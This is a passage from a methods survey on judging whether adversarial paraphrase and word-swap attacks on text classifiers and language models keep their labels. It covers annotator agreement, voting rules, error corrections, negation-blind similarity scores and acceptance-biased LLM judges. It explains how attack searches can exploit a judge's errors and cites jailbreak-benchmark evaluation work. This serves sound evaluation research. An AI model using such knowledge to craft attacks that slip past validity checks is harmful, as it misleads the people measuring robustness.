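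| Task | Unaltered texts | All attacked texts | SCPN's paraphrases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 | 0.738 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| MNLI | 0.615 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| RTE | 0.602 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| QNLI | 0.684 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| QQP | 0.691 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

If both labels are equally common, the SST-2 figures imply that two workers agreed about 87 percent of the time on unaltered texts and 63 percent on attacked ones. On QNLI, agreement fell from 84 to about 56 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Agreement was about as low for SCPN's paraphrases as for the other attacks, so the problem isn't limited to clumsy word swaps.

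The gap between the unaltered and attacked texts may overstate the damage the attack did. The unaltered texts were a random sample, but the attacked texts all came from sentences on which the attack had changed a classifier's answer. Some of those sentences may have been hard to label before the attack altered them.

Agreement was much higher on the texts AdvGLUE kept, at 0.52 for SST-2 and 0.67 for MNLI. Much of this rise comes from AdvGLUE's four-vote rule, which guarantees that at least 6 of the 10 annotator pairs agree on every kept text.

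Annotators also disagree when judging meaning. Przybyła and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 for the two annotators who first judged each rewrite in the InCrediblAE contest. Cohen's kappa is a version for two annotators that bases chance agreement on each one's own mix of answers. Here, 0.52 implies that they agreed on roughly 70 to 76 percent of the rewrites.

That figure pools six teams whose share of meaning-preserving rewrites ranged from 7 to 99 percent. For the team with 99 percent, kappa could be near zero even with almost perfect agreement. If two annotators had each rejected a different one of its 100 rewrites, they would have agreed on 98 and had a kappa of about −0.01.

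### Careless work, unclear instructions and garbled text

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) attributes labelling error to the difficulty of the item, the annotator's lasting tendencies and momentary lapses. An annotator without medical knowledge may label a true claim about vitamin D "false" every time, while a tired annotator may label a claim about Venus correctly one day and wrongly the next. Asking the same people to label the same texts twice helps distinguish these cases.

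Careless workers are common enough to matter. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) collected 100 labels for each of several thousand examples to build the ChaosNLI dataset. For its textual entailment examples, about 40 percent of applicants failed a test of five easy questions, and later checks blocked 14 percent. The workers who passed got only about 92 percent of the hidden check questions right, although more than 95 percent of an earlier group had agreed on each answer.

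Screening can also remove careful annotators. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) used 12 control items on which all five original annotators had agreed. The plan was to drop anyone who gave a different label, but the study found that annotators had legitimate reasons for doing so even on these items.

Carelessness alone is unlikely to explain AdvGLUE's low agreement, because workers from the same qualified group had agreed well on the unaltered texts. They could have become less careful during the main task, but only a very large change would have lowered kappa from 0.684 to 0.11.

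Unclear instructions cause disagreement even when the text is clear. For instance, annotators may not know whether to assume two sentences refer to the same person or the same time. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) treats this as a design fault that better guidelines can fix, unlike ambiguity in the text. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) notes that expert annotators often worked from dozens of pages of guidelines, while crowdworkers now get a few phrases.

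Annotation instructions for paraphrase attacks need to specify whether a change of tone or a lost detail counts as a change of meaning. InCrediblAE's guidelines included such a rule for names, years and locations. Without one, an annotator may accept a rewrite that another rejects, even though both understand it the same way.

Garbled text is hard to distinguish from text whose label has changed, because both lower the share of readers who choose the gold label. The survey of word-level attacks by Dyrmishi and colleagues helps separate the two, because readers rated both clarity and how well the text preserved the original meaning.

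| Attack | Readers chose the gold label | Clarity (1–4) | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 2.88 | 1.70 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 2.64 | 1.70 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.26 | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 3.06 | 2.67 |

CLARE's texts were the second clearest among the nine attacks, but readers often chose a different label, probably because the attack had changed the meaning of many texts. PWWS produced the least clear texts, yet readers still chose the gold label three times out of four. A study that only collects labels can't distinguish changed meaning from unclear writing, but an extra option such as "makes no sense" would help.

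### Sentences on which careful readers differ

Some disagreement remains after researchers remove careless workers. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski studied this in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), using unaltered sentence pairs from five entailment datasets. They asked 50 people per pair to mark on a slider how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. After removing unreliable workers and unusable answers, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

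If everyone sees the same answer and disagreement is only noise, the ratings should form a single bell curve around that answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted this model, and another that allowed several groups of raters, to most of the ratings for each pair. They checked which model better predicted ten held-back ratings.

The ratings for most pairs had a single peak, but for 20 percent of pairs the flexible model found a second group with more than a fifth of the total weight. In one such pair, raters disagreed about whether swatting something necessarily means hitting it forcefully. Averaging the two groups' answers would give a value that few people in either group chose.

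Disagreement grew when raters had more context. In a second experiment, raters judged the same pairs of words alone, within sentences and within a full paragraph, and the variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. For example, people agreed that boating might or might not involve picnicking until they read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal. Some of the increase may be noise, because longer texts are more tiring to judge. But tiredness wouldn't explain why ratings split into separate groups more often with sentences or paragraphs than with words alone.

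ChaosNLI shows which disagreements more votes can settle. Nie and colleagues chose SNLI and MNLI pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. After they collected 100 new labels per pair, the majority label changed for 25 percent of the SNLI pairs and 32 percent of the MNLI pairs.

In one pair, the first sentence describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the second says that she is listening to music. Three of the original five annotators said that the second sentence followed from the first, but 93 of the 100 new ones said that it didn't necessarily, so five votes were too few. In another pair, a person glides at sunrise with a huge parachute, and the second sentence describes the person as "falling to safety". The new votes split 50 to 50, so even 100 annotators don't produce a single answer.

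Nie and colleagues then had a different group provide another 100 labels for a sample of the pairs. The two groups' majority labels still differed on 14 percent of the MNLI pairs.

Later work has found that mistakes and real differences often occur in the same examples. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 of the MNLI pairs from ChaosNLI and explain each label in a sentence. At least a month later, the annotators judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them.

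In 37.6 percent of the pairs, at least one label lost the support of everyone who had chosen it. One pair consisted of a statement that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents and a claim that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator had chosen "entailment" and another "contradiction", but both later rejected their own explanations, leaving only "neutral", which the other two annotators had chosen.

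Removing labels that annotators no longer supported raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. Keeping only labels whose explanations most of the other annotators accepted raised it to 0.69. Some rise was inevitable, because both steps remove labels that someone had doubts about. The pairs still averaged 1.28 accepted labels each, and Weber-Genzel and colleagues argue that perfect agreement is impossible even in data without errors.

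Mistakes may account for a smaller share of disagreement in tasks other than entailment. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of human preferences about language models' answers, in which error alone explained less than a quarter of the disagreements. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (November 2026) also describes disagreement as potentially meaningful.

These studies used unaltered text, so they don't show how many paraphrase flips are ambiguous, but they suggest that ambiguous examples could be overrepresented among the flips. In ChaosNLI, the accuracy of standard classifiers fell from about 90 percent on the examples where people agreed most to about 50 percent where they agreed least. An attack that searches for paraphrases that change a classifier's answer will probably succeed more easily on examples that people disagree about.

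### What voting rules do

Studies use a voting rule to combine several annotators' labels into one verdict. The next table shows the share of rewrites that different rules would accept as keeping the gold label, assuming that annotators make mistakes independently. For clear rewrites, it uses the accuracy of AdvGLUE's workers on unaltered texts, which was 89.2 percent for SST-2 and 80.4 percent for MNLI.

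| Votes needed for the gold label | Label kept, SST-2 | Label kept, MNLI | Readers evenly split | Label reversed, SST-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 1 | 89.2% | 80.4% | 50% | 10.8% |
| 2 of 3 | 96.8% | 90.0% | 50% | 3.2% |
| 3 of 5 | 98.9% | 94.5% | 50% | 1.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 90.7% | 74.5% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 56.5% | 33.6% | 3% | Under 0.1% |

AdvGLUE's rule, which requires at least four of five votes, would reject about 9 percent of good examples on SST-2 and 25 percent on MNLI. For MNLI, the calculation is 1 − (0.804⁵ + 5 × 0.804⁴ × 0.196). But the rule would also accept almost no reversed labels and only about a fifth of evenly split texts.

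That is a sensible trade-off for a benchmark, where a wrong label does more harm than a lost example. It is less suitable for estimating an attack's success rate, because every good example rejected lowers the estimate. A simple majority loses far fewer good examples but accepts half of those on which annotators' opinion is evenly split, however many annotators are used.

AdvGLUE's workers don't make mistakes independently. If they did, the majority vote of five workers would match the gold label on at least 94.5 percent of unaltered MNLI texts, but it matched on only 85 percent. On SST-2, the figures are 98.9 and 95 percent.

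Suppose workers choose the gold label 91 percent of the time on most MNLI texts, but only 20 percent of the time on the 15 percent that are difficult or mislabelled. These rates reproduce the workers' individual and majority accuracy. The four-vote rule would then reject about 21 percent of unaltered texts instead of 25 percent. A similar calculation for SST-2 still gives about 9 percent.

The same rule rejected 63 percent of the word-level examples that AdvGLUE's annotators saw, so ordinary disagreement can't account for most of the rejections, though it could account for a noticeable part, especially on MNLI.

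### Correcting for annotator error

Annotators' answers to unaltered texts also make it possible to correct an estimate of label preservation. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants gave the dataset's label to 88.78 percent of originals and 71.86 percent of attacked texts. Let v be the share of attacked texts that kept their label. Readers should choose the gold label for 88.78 percent of those texts. If the label has reversed, they should choose the old one only by mistake, 11.22 percent of the time. So

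0.7186 = 0.8878v + 0.1122(1 − v)

v = (0.7186 − 0.1122) / (0.8878 − 0.1122) ≈ 0.78

About 78 percent of the attacked texts kept their label, not 72 percent. The 22 percent whose label changed is larger than the 17-point gap between originals and attacked texts because some readers mistakenly choose the old label after it has changed. With about 1,900 judgements of each kind, the sampling error is roughly 3 points either way.

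The calculation makes several assumptions:

- There are only two labels, so a text that loses one deserves the other.
- Readers are as accurate on attacked texts as on originals.
- Every text has one correct label.
- The originals were as easy to label as the attacked texts had been before the attack.

The last assumption is reasonable here because both sets came from the same collection of successful attacks. The method also doesn't require knowing whether the 11 percent disagreement on originals came from readers' mistakes or wrong gold labels, as long as the rate is the same in both sets.

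The assumption that readers label attacked texts as accurately as original ones is less plausible. If garbling raised their error rate on attacked texts to 20 percent, the same 71.86 percent would imply that 86 percent of those texts had kept their label.

Ambiguous texts cause a larger problem. Suppose no labels reversed, but some texts became so unclear that readers split evenly on their labels. Then the 71.86 percent would mean that 56 percent of texts clearly kept their label and 44 percent became ambiguous. The equation's estimate of 78 percent effectively counts half of those ambiguous texts as valid and half as reversed.

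The two explanations differ even more for BAE and CLARE, where readers chose the gold label only 55.4 percent of the time. The equation gives 57 percent preserved and 43 percent reversed, but the same result could come from 14 percent preserved, 86 percent ambiguous and none reversed. Collecting several votes per text would show which explanation is closer to the truth, because readers agree on the opposite label when the meaning is reversed and split when the text is ambiguous.

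The correction can also give a rough figure for paraphrases. In the 2018 check of SCPN's flips on film reviews, workers matched the gold label 77.1 percent of the time. Those workers didn't label the originals, but AdvGLUE's workers made errors on 10.8 percent of unaltered SST-2 texts. If SCPN's workers made errors at the same rate, the 77.1 percent counts individual votes, and few of the paraphrases were ambiguous, then about 85 percent of the flips kept their label. That would raise the validity-adjusted success rate from 32 to 35 percent.

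With three labels, a reader who makes a mistake can choose either of two wrong ones. If both are equally likely, the chance of choosing the old label after the correct label has changed is half the error rate, so 0.1122 in the second part of the equation would become 0.0561.

### How should an ambiguous rewrite count?

Suppose an attack on 100 correctly classified originals flips the model's prediction on 60. Annotators agree that 30 of those 60 paraphrases keep the gold label and 10 deserve another one, and they split evenly on the other 20. There are three ways to count those 20.

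| Treatment of split texts | Calculation | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failed attacks | 30/100 | 30% |
| Partial successes, with half credit | (30 + 10)/100 | 40% |
| Set aside | 30/80 | 37.5% |

Adversarial examples that annotators disagree on can be counted as failed attacks, on the grounds that a classifier makes an error only if there is a correct answer for it to miss. If half of careful readers agree with the classifier's new answer, the changed prediction is weak evidence of a fault. AdvGLUE's curated ASR follows this rule. But the original text may have been just as ambiguous, in which case the attack is counted as a failure because of a flaw in the dataset.

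Partial credit fits cases where the attacker wants to reach many readers. If 60 percent of people still recognise a reworded post as abuse, the attack has delivered abuse to 60 percent of its audience, and a success score of 0.6 reflects that. Partial credit also fits tasks where, as Chew and colleagues put it, the true label may differ from person to person. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, and Nie and colleagues, go further and recommend comparing a model's predictions with the full range of human answers instead of a single label.

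But the score needs many votes per text to be reliable, and it mixes ambiguity with annotators' mistakes. AdvGLUE's workers would give even a perfectly clear review a score of only about 0.89. An attack that produced only evenly split texts could also reach a 50 percent success rate without exposing a definite model error.

Setting split texts aside makes sense for comparing classifiers on questions that have answers, but it is risky for comparing attacks. An attack that makes most texts unintelligible would be judged only on the few that remained intelligible. In the example, if annotators split on 50 of the 60 flips and the other 10 were valid, the success rate would be 10 of the remaining 50 texts, or 20 percent, although only 10 of the 100 originals led to a valid flip.

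Labels for the original texts can settle many of these cases. If readers agreed about the original but split over the rewrite, the attack probably caused the ambiguity, and a study of classifier errors should count the attack as a failure. If readers were already split over the original, the study should exclude the pair for every attack and classifier. Publishing vote counts lets others recalculate the success rate under a different rule.

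## Can automatic filters or language models replace the annotators?

Automatic checks can discard many bad rewrites with little effort, but they make too many mistakes to determine on their own how many of an attack's flips are valid. Similarity scores often miss a lost negation. Language models asked to compare two texts tend to accept too many rewrites. In two studies that compared their judgments with people's, about a quarter to a half of the rewrites they accepted were invalid. Researchers can still use a language model to judge most of their texts if people label a sample to measure how often the model is wrong.

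### Similarity scores

A common filter turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and compares the two lists by cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. An attack keeps a candidate if its score is above a cutoff.

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tested nine embedding models on the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Each model scored the headline's similarity to its negation and to the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", which people had rated as almost equivalent (0.96 out of 1). Eight models scored the negation higher than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave both the same score. One model gave the negation 0.94 and the paraphrase 0.82. For all nine, a cutoff low enough to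 accept the paraphrase would also have accepted the negation.

Cao found similar errors beyond the headline by using a program to negate sentences from a large collection of pairs that people had rated for similarity. Even for pairs rated 0.8 or higher, the models ranked the true paraphrase above the negation only 77 percent of the time. Cao attributes this to the models' scores reflecting topic and sentence structure, which "the horse is white" and "the horse is not white" share, more than negation.

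*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example of sentence similarity in SONAR, the program *SPARTA* uses to turn sentences into numbers and back. Adding "very well" to a long sentence about grant funding gave a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the two sentences raised it to 0.98. *SPARTA* penalises its search for moving far from the original in SONAR's numerical space, but this penalty evidently can't be relied on to keep a "not" in place.

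BERTScore matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other, taking context into account, and averages the results in both directions. It therefore penalizes paraphrases less than a count of shared words does. But if a rewrite of "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" drops "no", the other eight words still have excellent matches. *LexFlip* (2026), which tests similarity measures on legal sentences, found that one version of BERTScore gave an average of 0.982 to sentences that reversed the law. Identical sentences scored 1 and unrelated statutes 0.193, so reversing the law lowered the score by about 2 percent of the difference between those two.

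BLEURT is a language model trained to predict how people would score a text against a reference. Przybyła and colleagues chose it for BODEGA partly because they expected it to detect small edits that change the whole meaning, such as a negation. But Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, found that BLEURT-20, the version used in BODEGA, gave a negated sentence a score of 0.67. In the InCrediblAE contest, BLEURT also gave high scores to many rewrites that people rejected.

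Anschütz and colleagues retrained a small version of BLEURT on tens of thousands of negated and paraphrased sentences. The next table shows how strongly the original and retrained versions reacted to different kinds of damage in a set of translations. Higher numbers mean a stronger reaction.

| Damage | BLEURT-20 | Retrained version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| Word replaced by its opposite | 0.09 | 0.38 |
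| Number replaced | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Misspelling | 0.06 | 0.28 |

The retraining largely fixed the problem with negation but did little for numbers, which fact-checking labels often depend on. The new version is also more sensitive to misspellings, which rarely change a label. Fixing the score for one kind of error therefore didn't make it a general test of meaning.

### Entailment models

An entailment model estimates whether one text follows from another or contradicts it, so it is better suited to catching reversals. The simplest filter rejects rewrites that contradict the original. Roth and colleagues used one, but many rewrites that changed the label still got through. This kind of filter misses rewrites that only leave something out, because an omission doesn't contradict the original.

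A stricter filter requires each text to follow from the other. If a review calls a film "moody and heartbreaking" and the paraphrase says only "moody", the paraphrase follows from the review but not the reverse, so the filter rejects it. Because the filter tests whether the meaning is preserved, it also rejects many rewrites that keep their label.

On the legal sentences in *LexFlip*, a two-way entailment model did far better than the similarity scores. Reversing a sentence's legal meaning lowered the model's score by 67 percent of its range, and the model scored the identical sentence above the reversed one in 93.3 percent of cases. But its average score for a sentence paired with itself was only 0.78. A cutoff of 0.9 would probably reject many exact copies, so researchers have to set the cutoff using pairs that people have labelled.

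### Language models as judges

A language model can also read both texts and decide whether the rewrite is valid. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), which generates adversarial texts, uses one for this because BERTScore and cosine similarity were poor measures of quality.

*SPARTA*, published in October 2025, provides the most detailed check of such a judge. It attacks image models rather than text classifiers, but the judge's task is the same. The researchers labelled 310 pairs of original and reworded requests themselves and compared their labels with those of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. In the table, precision is the share of accepted pairs that were valid, and recall is the share of valid pairs that the judge accepted.

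| Set-up | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short instruction | 48.0% | 96.4% |
| Five-point scale with every score defined, ten examples | 48.0% | 99.1% |
| Five-point scale with only 1 and 5 defined, ten examples | 53.0% | 94.6% |
| The same, plus two filters | 67.1% | 84.7% |

These rates imply that 111 of the 310 pairs were valid. With the best instruction alone, Qwen3 accepted 198 pairs, 93 of which were invalid. Most of the errors were pairs with the highest possible score, 5, so raising the cutoff couldn't help.

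Some of the invalid rewrites were close to riddles. One replaced "the sauce" with a long description of something that was neither the main ingredient nor the garnish. The description could equally have meant oil or dressing, but language models still rated the rewrite as a valid paraphrase.

To fix this, the researchers improved the instruction, counted only a score of 5 as valid and added two filters. One filter rejected any rewrite that changed the capitalisation or the final punctuation. The other required a cosine similarity of at least 0.825. Together, the filters removed 47 of the 93 invalid pairs and 11 valid ones. Cosine similarity is useful here because the riddles differed greatly from the original wording, which embeddings can detect. A third of the accepted pairs were still invalid.

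The precision figures may not apply to ordinary outputs. The researchers included 60 rewrites more than twice as long as the original because they had noticed problems with long ones. They also counted a paraphrase as invalid if it was missing a capital letter or full stop, so some of the judge's "errors" wouldn't matter to anyone checking meaning. But they chose the cosine cutoff using the same 310 pairs, which probably makes the 67.1 percent slightly optimistic.

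*SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found the same bias towards acceptance. Its attack rephrases exam questions to make language models answer wrongly, and GPT-4.1-Mini checks whether each rephrasing is equivalent to the original. The checker accepted every rephrasing that either of two human annotators accepted. But one annotator rejected 23 percent of the rephrasings the checker accepted, and the other rejected 32 percent. These percentages are rough, because the published rates are consistent with a sample of only 52 pairs.

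Liang and colleagues also report an equivalence error of 0.00 for their attack, but they measured it with the same checker that controlled the search. Because the search discards any rephrasing the checker rejects, the error was bound to be about zero, whatever people would have thought of the questions.

In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to judge whether reworded questions were equivalent to the originals, and checked 150 examples with two annotators. The judge's Cohen's kappa was 0.680 with one annotator and 0.639 with the other, which Sharma and colleagues consider substantial agreement.

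That is encouraging, but kappa doesn't show which way the errors go. Two careful people may disagree in both directions, so their errors partly cancel out in the average. A judge that mostly errs by accepting invalid examples will inflate the success rate, even if its kappa is just as high.

### GPT-4o and human readers on the same attacks

*LBA*, published in July 2026, asked GPT-4o for the task label instead of a comparison with the original. Its consistency rate is

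consistency rate = (adversarial texts to which GPT-4o gives the gold label) / (all adversarial texts)

This is an automatic version of the label-preservation rate. Ten volunteers also labelled the sentiment of 50 adversarial texts per attack. These are the results for film reviews, all from word-level attacks on BERT:

| Attack | GPT-4o chose the gold label | Volunteers chose the gold label |
| --- | --- | --- |
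| HLA | 60.6% | 62.8% |
| HQA-Attack | 62.4% | 65.2% |
| LeapAttack | 65.5% | 67.5% |
| TextHoaxer | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| *LBA* | 66.2% | 70.4% |

The two columns never differ by more than about 4 points, and both have the same attack first and the same one last. But GPT-4o labelled texts from attacks that could query the classifier 50 times, while the volunteers labelled texts from attacks allowed 100 queries. The extra queries let the attacks change fewer words, so the volunteers probably had slightly easier texts.

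Similar averages also don't show that GPT-4o and people would agree about a particular review. If two judges independently chose the gold label for 66 percent of the same texts, they would agree on only 55 percent of them (0.66² + 0.34²). GPT-4o's labels may be good enough to compare average damage across attacks, but deciding which individual flips to remove requires agreement on each text, which *LBA* doesn't report.

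GPT-4o also chose the gold label for only 91.5 percent of the original film reviews, so some of the remaining third of adversarial texts still fit their original label.

### Why searching makes a judge's errors worse

A judge that rarely errs on a single rewrite can still be wrong about most originals if the attack gets many tries. Suppose that every candidate for an original changes the classifier's answer but is invalid, and that the judge wrongly accepts each one with probability f. If the errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of K candidates is

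1 − (1 − f)ᴷ

With f = 5 percent and K = 48, the number of candidates that Roth and colleagues allowed, this is 1 − 0.95⁴⁸, or about 91 percent. A judge that correctly rejects 19 out of 20 invalid rewrites would therefore still count the attack as successful on about nine out of ten originals for which the attack found no valid rewrite.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026), a paper on safety evaluations of chat models, uses the same formula. In its illustration, an evaluator with a 1 percent false-positive rate has about a 39.5 percent chance of wrongly reporting at least one success when given 50 opportunities.

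In practice, many candidates won't change the classifier's answer. If only one in five is an invalid flip, the chance of a false success falls to 0.2 × 0.05 = 1 percent per candidate, but the chance of at least one among 48 candidates is still about 38 percent.

The judge's errors aren't independent either. If it rejects one bad rewrite of a sentence, it will probably reject similar ones, which makes a false success less likely than the formula suggests. But an attack that learns from its successes can make a false success more likely, because once it finds a kind of rewrite that the judge wrongly accepts, it can produce more of them.

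In *SPARTA*, the judge still accepted 46 of the 199 invalid pairs (23 percent) after the remedy. At that rate, the chance that at least one of ten independent invalid candidates would pass is 93 percent. The sample contained unusually many difficult pairs, so the rate for ordinary candidates may well be lower.

Researchers should therefore test the judge on the rewrites that the search selects, because its accuracy on ordinary paraphrases is a poor guide to its accuracy on these. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend using a separate evaluator for the final result where possible, so that the search can't adapt to it. Sharma and colleagues did something similar for two of their attacks, using cosine similarity during the search and the language-model judge only at the end.

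### When the judge resembles the classifier

A judge that assigns labels is a classifier, so the attack may fool it too. This is most likely when the judge and the victim are versions of the same model, or when they learned from similar data and rely on the same words.

Suppose the judge and the victim were the same model. A flip is by definition a text to which the victim no longer gives the gold label, so the judge would also give it a different label and reject it as having changed the label. The validity-adjusted success rate would be zero, however many real errors the attack had found.

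Partial overlap has a milder effect of the same kind. Suppose an attack finds 100 valid flips. A judge that assesses 95 percent of them correctly would accept 95. If the judge shares the victim's mistake on 60, it can accept at most 40, and the classifier will look more robust than it is.

In *LBA*'s consistency test, GPT-4o judged texts aimed at BERT, a much older and smaller model, so their weaknesses probably overlapped little. *LBA* also attacked a version of GPT-4o directly and changed its answer on 72 percent of the film reviews. Some of those rewrites must no longer fit their original label, but it would be unwise to use GPT-4o to identify them, since they had already changed its answers.

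A judge that resembles the program writing the paraphrases creates the opposite risk. If a language model accepts "will benefit from reducing ten jobs" as a fair paraphrase of an announcement of job cuts, a closely related model may well accept it too. In *SECA*, GPT-4.1-Nano wrote the rephrasings and GPT-4.1-Mini, a larger model from the same family, checked them. Nobody has measured how much this similarity contributed to the rephrasings that the checker wrongly passed.

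### Correcting a judge with human labels

If people label a sample of flips, researchers can estimate the judge's two error rates and correct its overall result. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of valid flips that the judge accepts, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of invalid flips that it accepts. If v is the true valid share, the judge will accept a share

p = TPR × v + FPR × (1 − v)

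Solving for v gives

v = (p − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language models. The earlier correction for annotators' mistakes in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues has the same form.

In an invented example, people have labelled 100 flips as valid and 100 as invalid. The judge accepts 95 of the valid ones and 30 of the invalid ones, so its TPR is 0.95 and its FPR is 0.30. A new attack then flips the classifier's answer on 600 of 1,000 correctly classified originals, and the judge accepts 69 percent of those flips.

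v = (0.69 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.60

The judge's uncorrected verdicts give a success rate of 60 × 0.69, or about 41 percent. The corrected rate is 60 × 0.60, or 36 percent. With samples of this size, v has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the corrected rate could plausibly be from 31 to 41 percent.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable with a weak judge, one whose TPR and FPR are close together, because the formula divides by the difference. If the judge in the example accepted 60 percent of invalid flips instead of 30, the margin of error would grow to about 16 points. More human labels would reduce the margin, but beyond a certain point, having people label the new attack's flips directly is simpler.

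The example also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new attack as on the 200 labelled flips. That is doubtful if the earlier flips came from word swaps and the new ones are fluent paraphrases. It is safer to label a random sample of the new attack's own flips. Researchers can then start from the valid share that people found in the sample and use the judge's verdicts on all the flips to refine it:

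v = h + λ(p − pₛ)

Here h is the share of the sample that people judged valid, pₛ is the share of the same sample that the judge accepted, and p is the share of all flips that it accepted. If the judge accepts a larger share of the full set than of the sample, the sample probably has a lower share of valid flips than the full set, so the estimate goes up. λ is the weight that makes the estimate as precise as possible, and it shrinks towards zero when the judge's verdicts correlate only weakly with people's. A poor judge then does little harm, because the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

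Researchers can also test a judge without annotators by planting errors. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) does this by negating sentences, swapping "and" with "or", and replacing names and dates. The right verdict is usually known in advance, so running thousands of tests takes little effort. But these tests cover only the errors that someone thought to plant, so a judge could pass all of them and still accept the riddle about the sauce.
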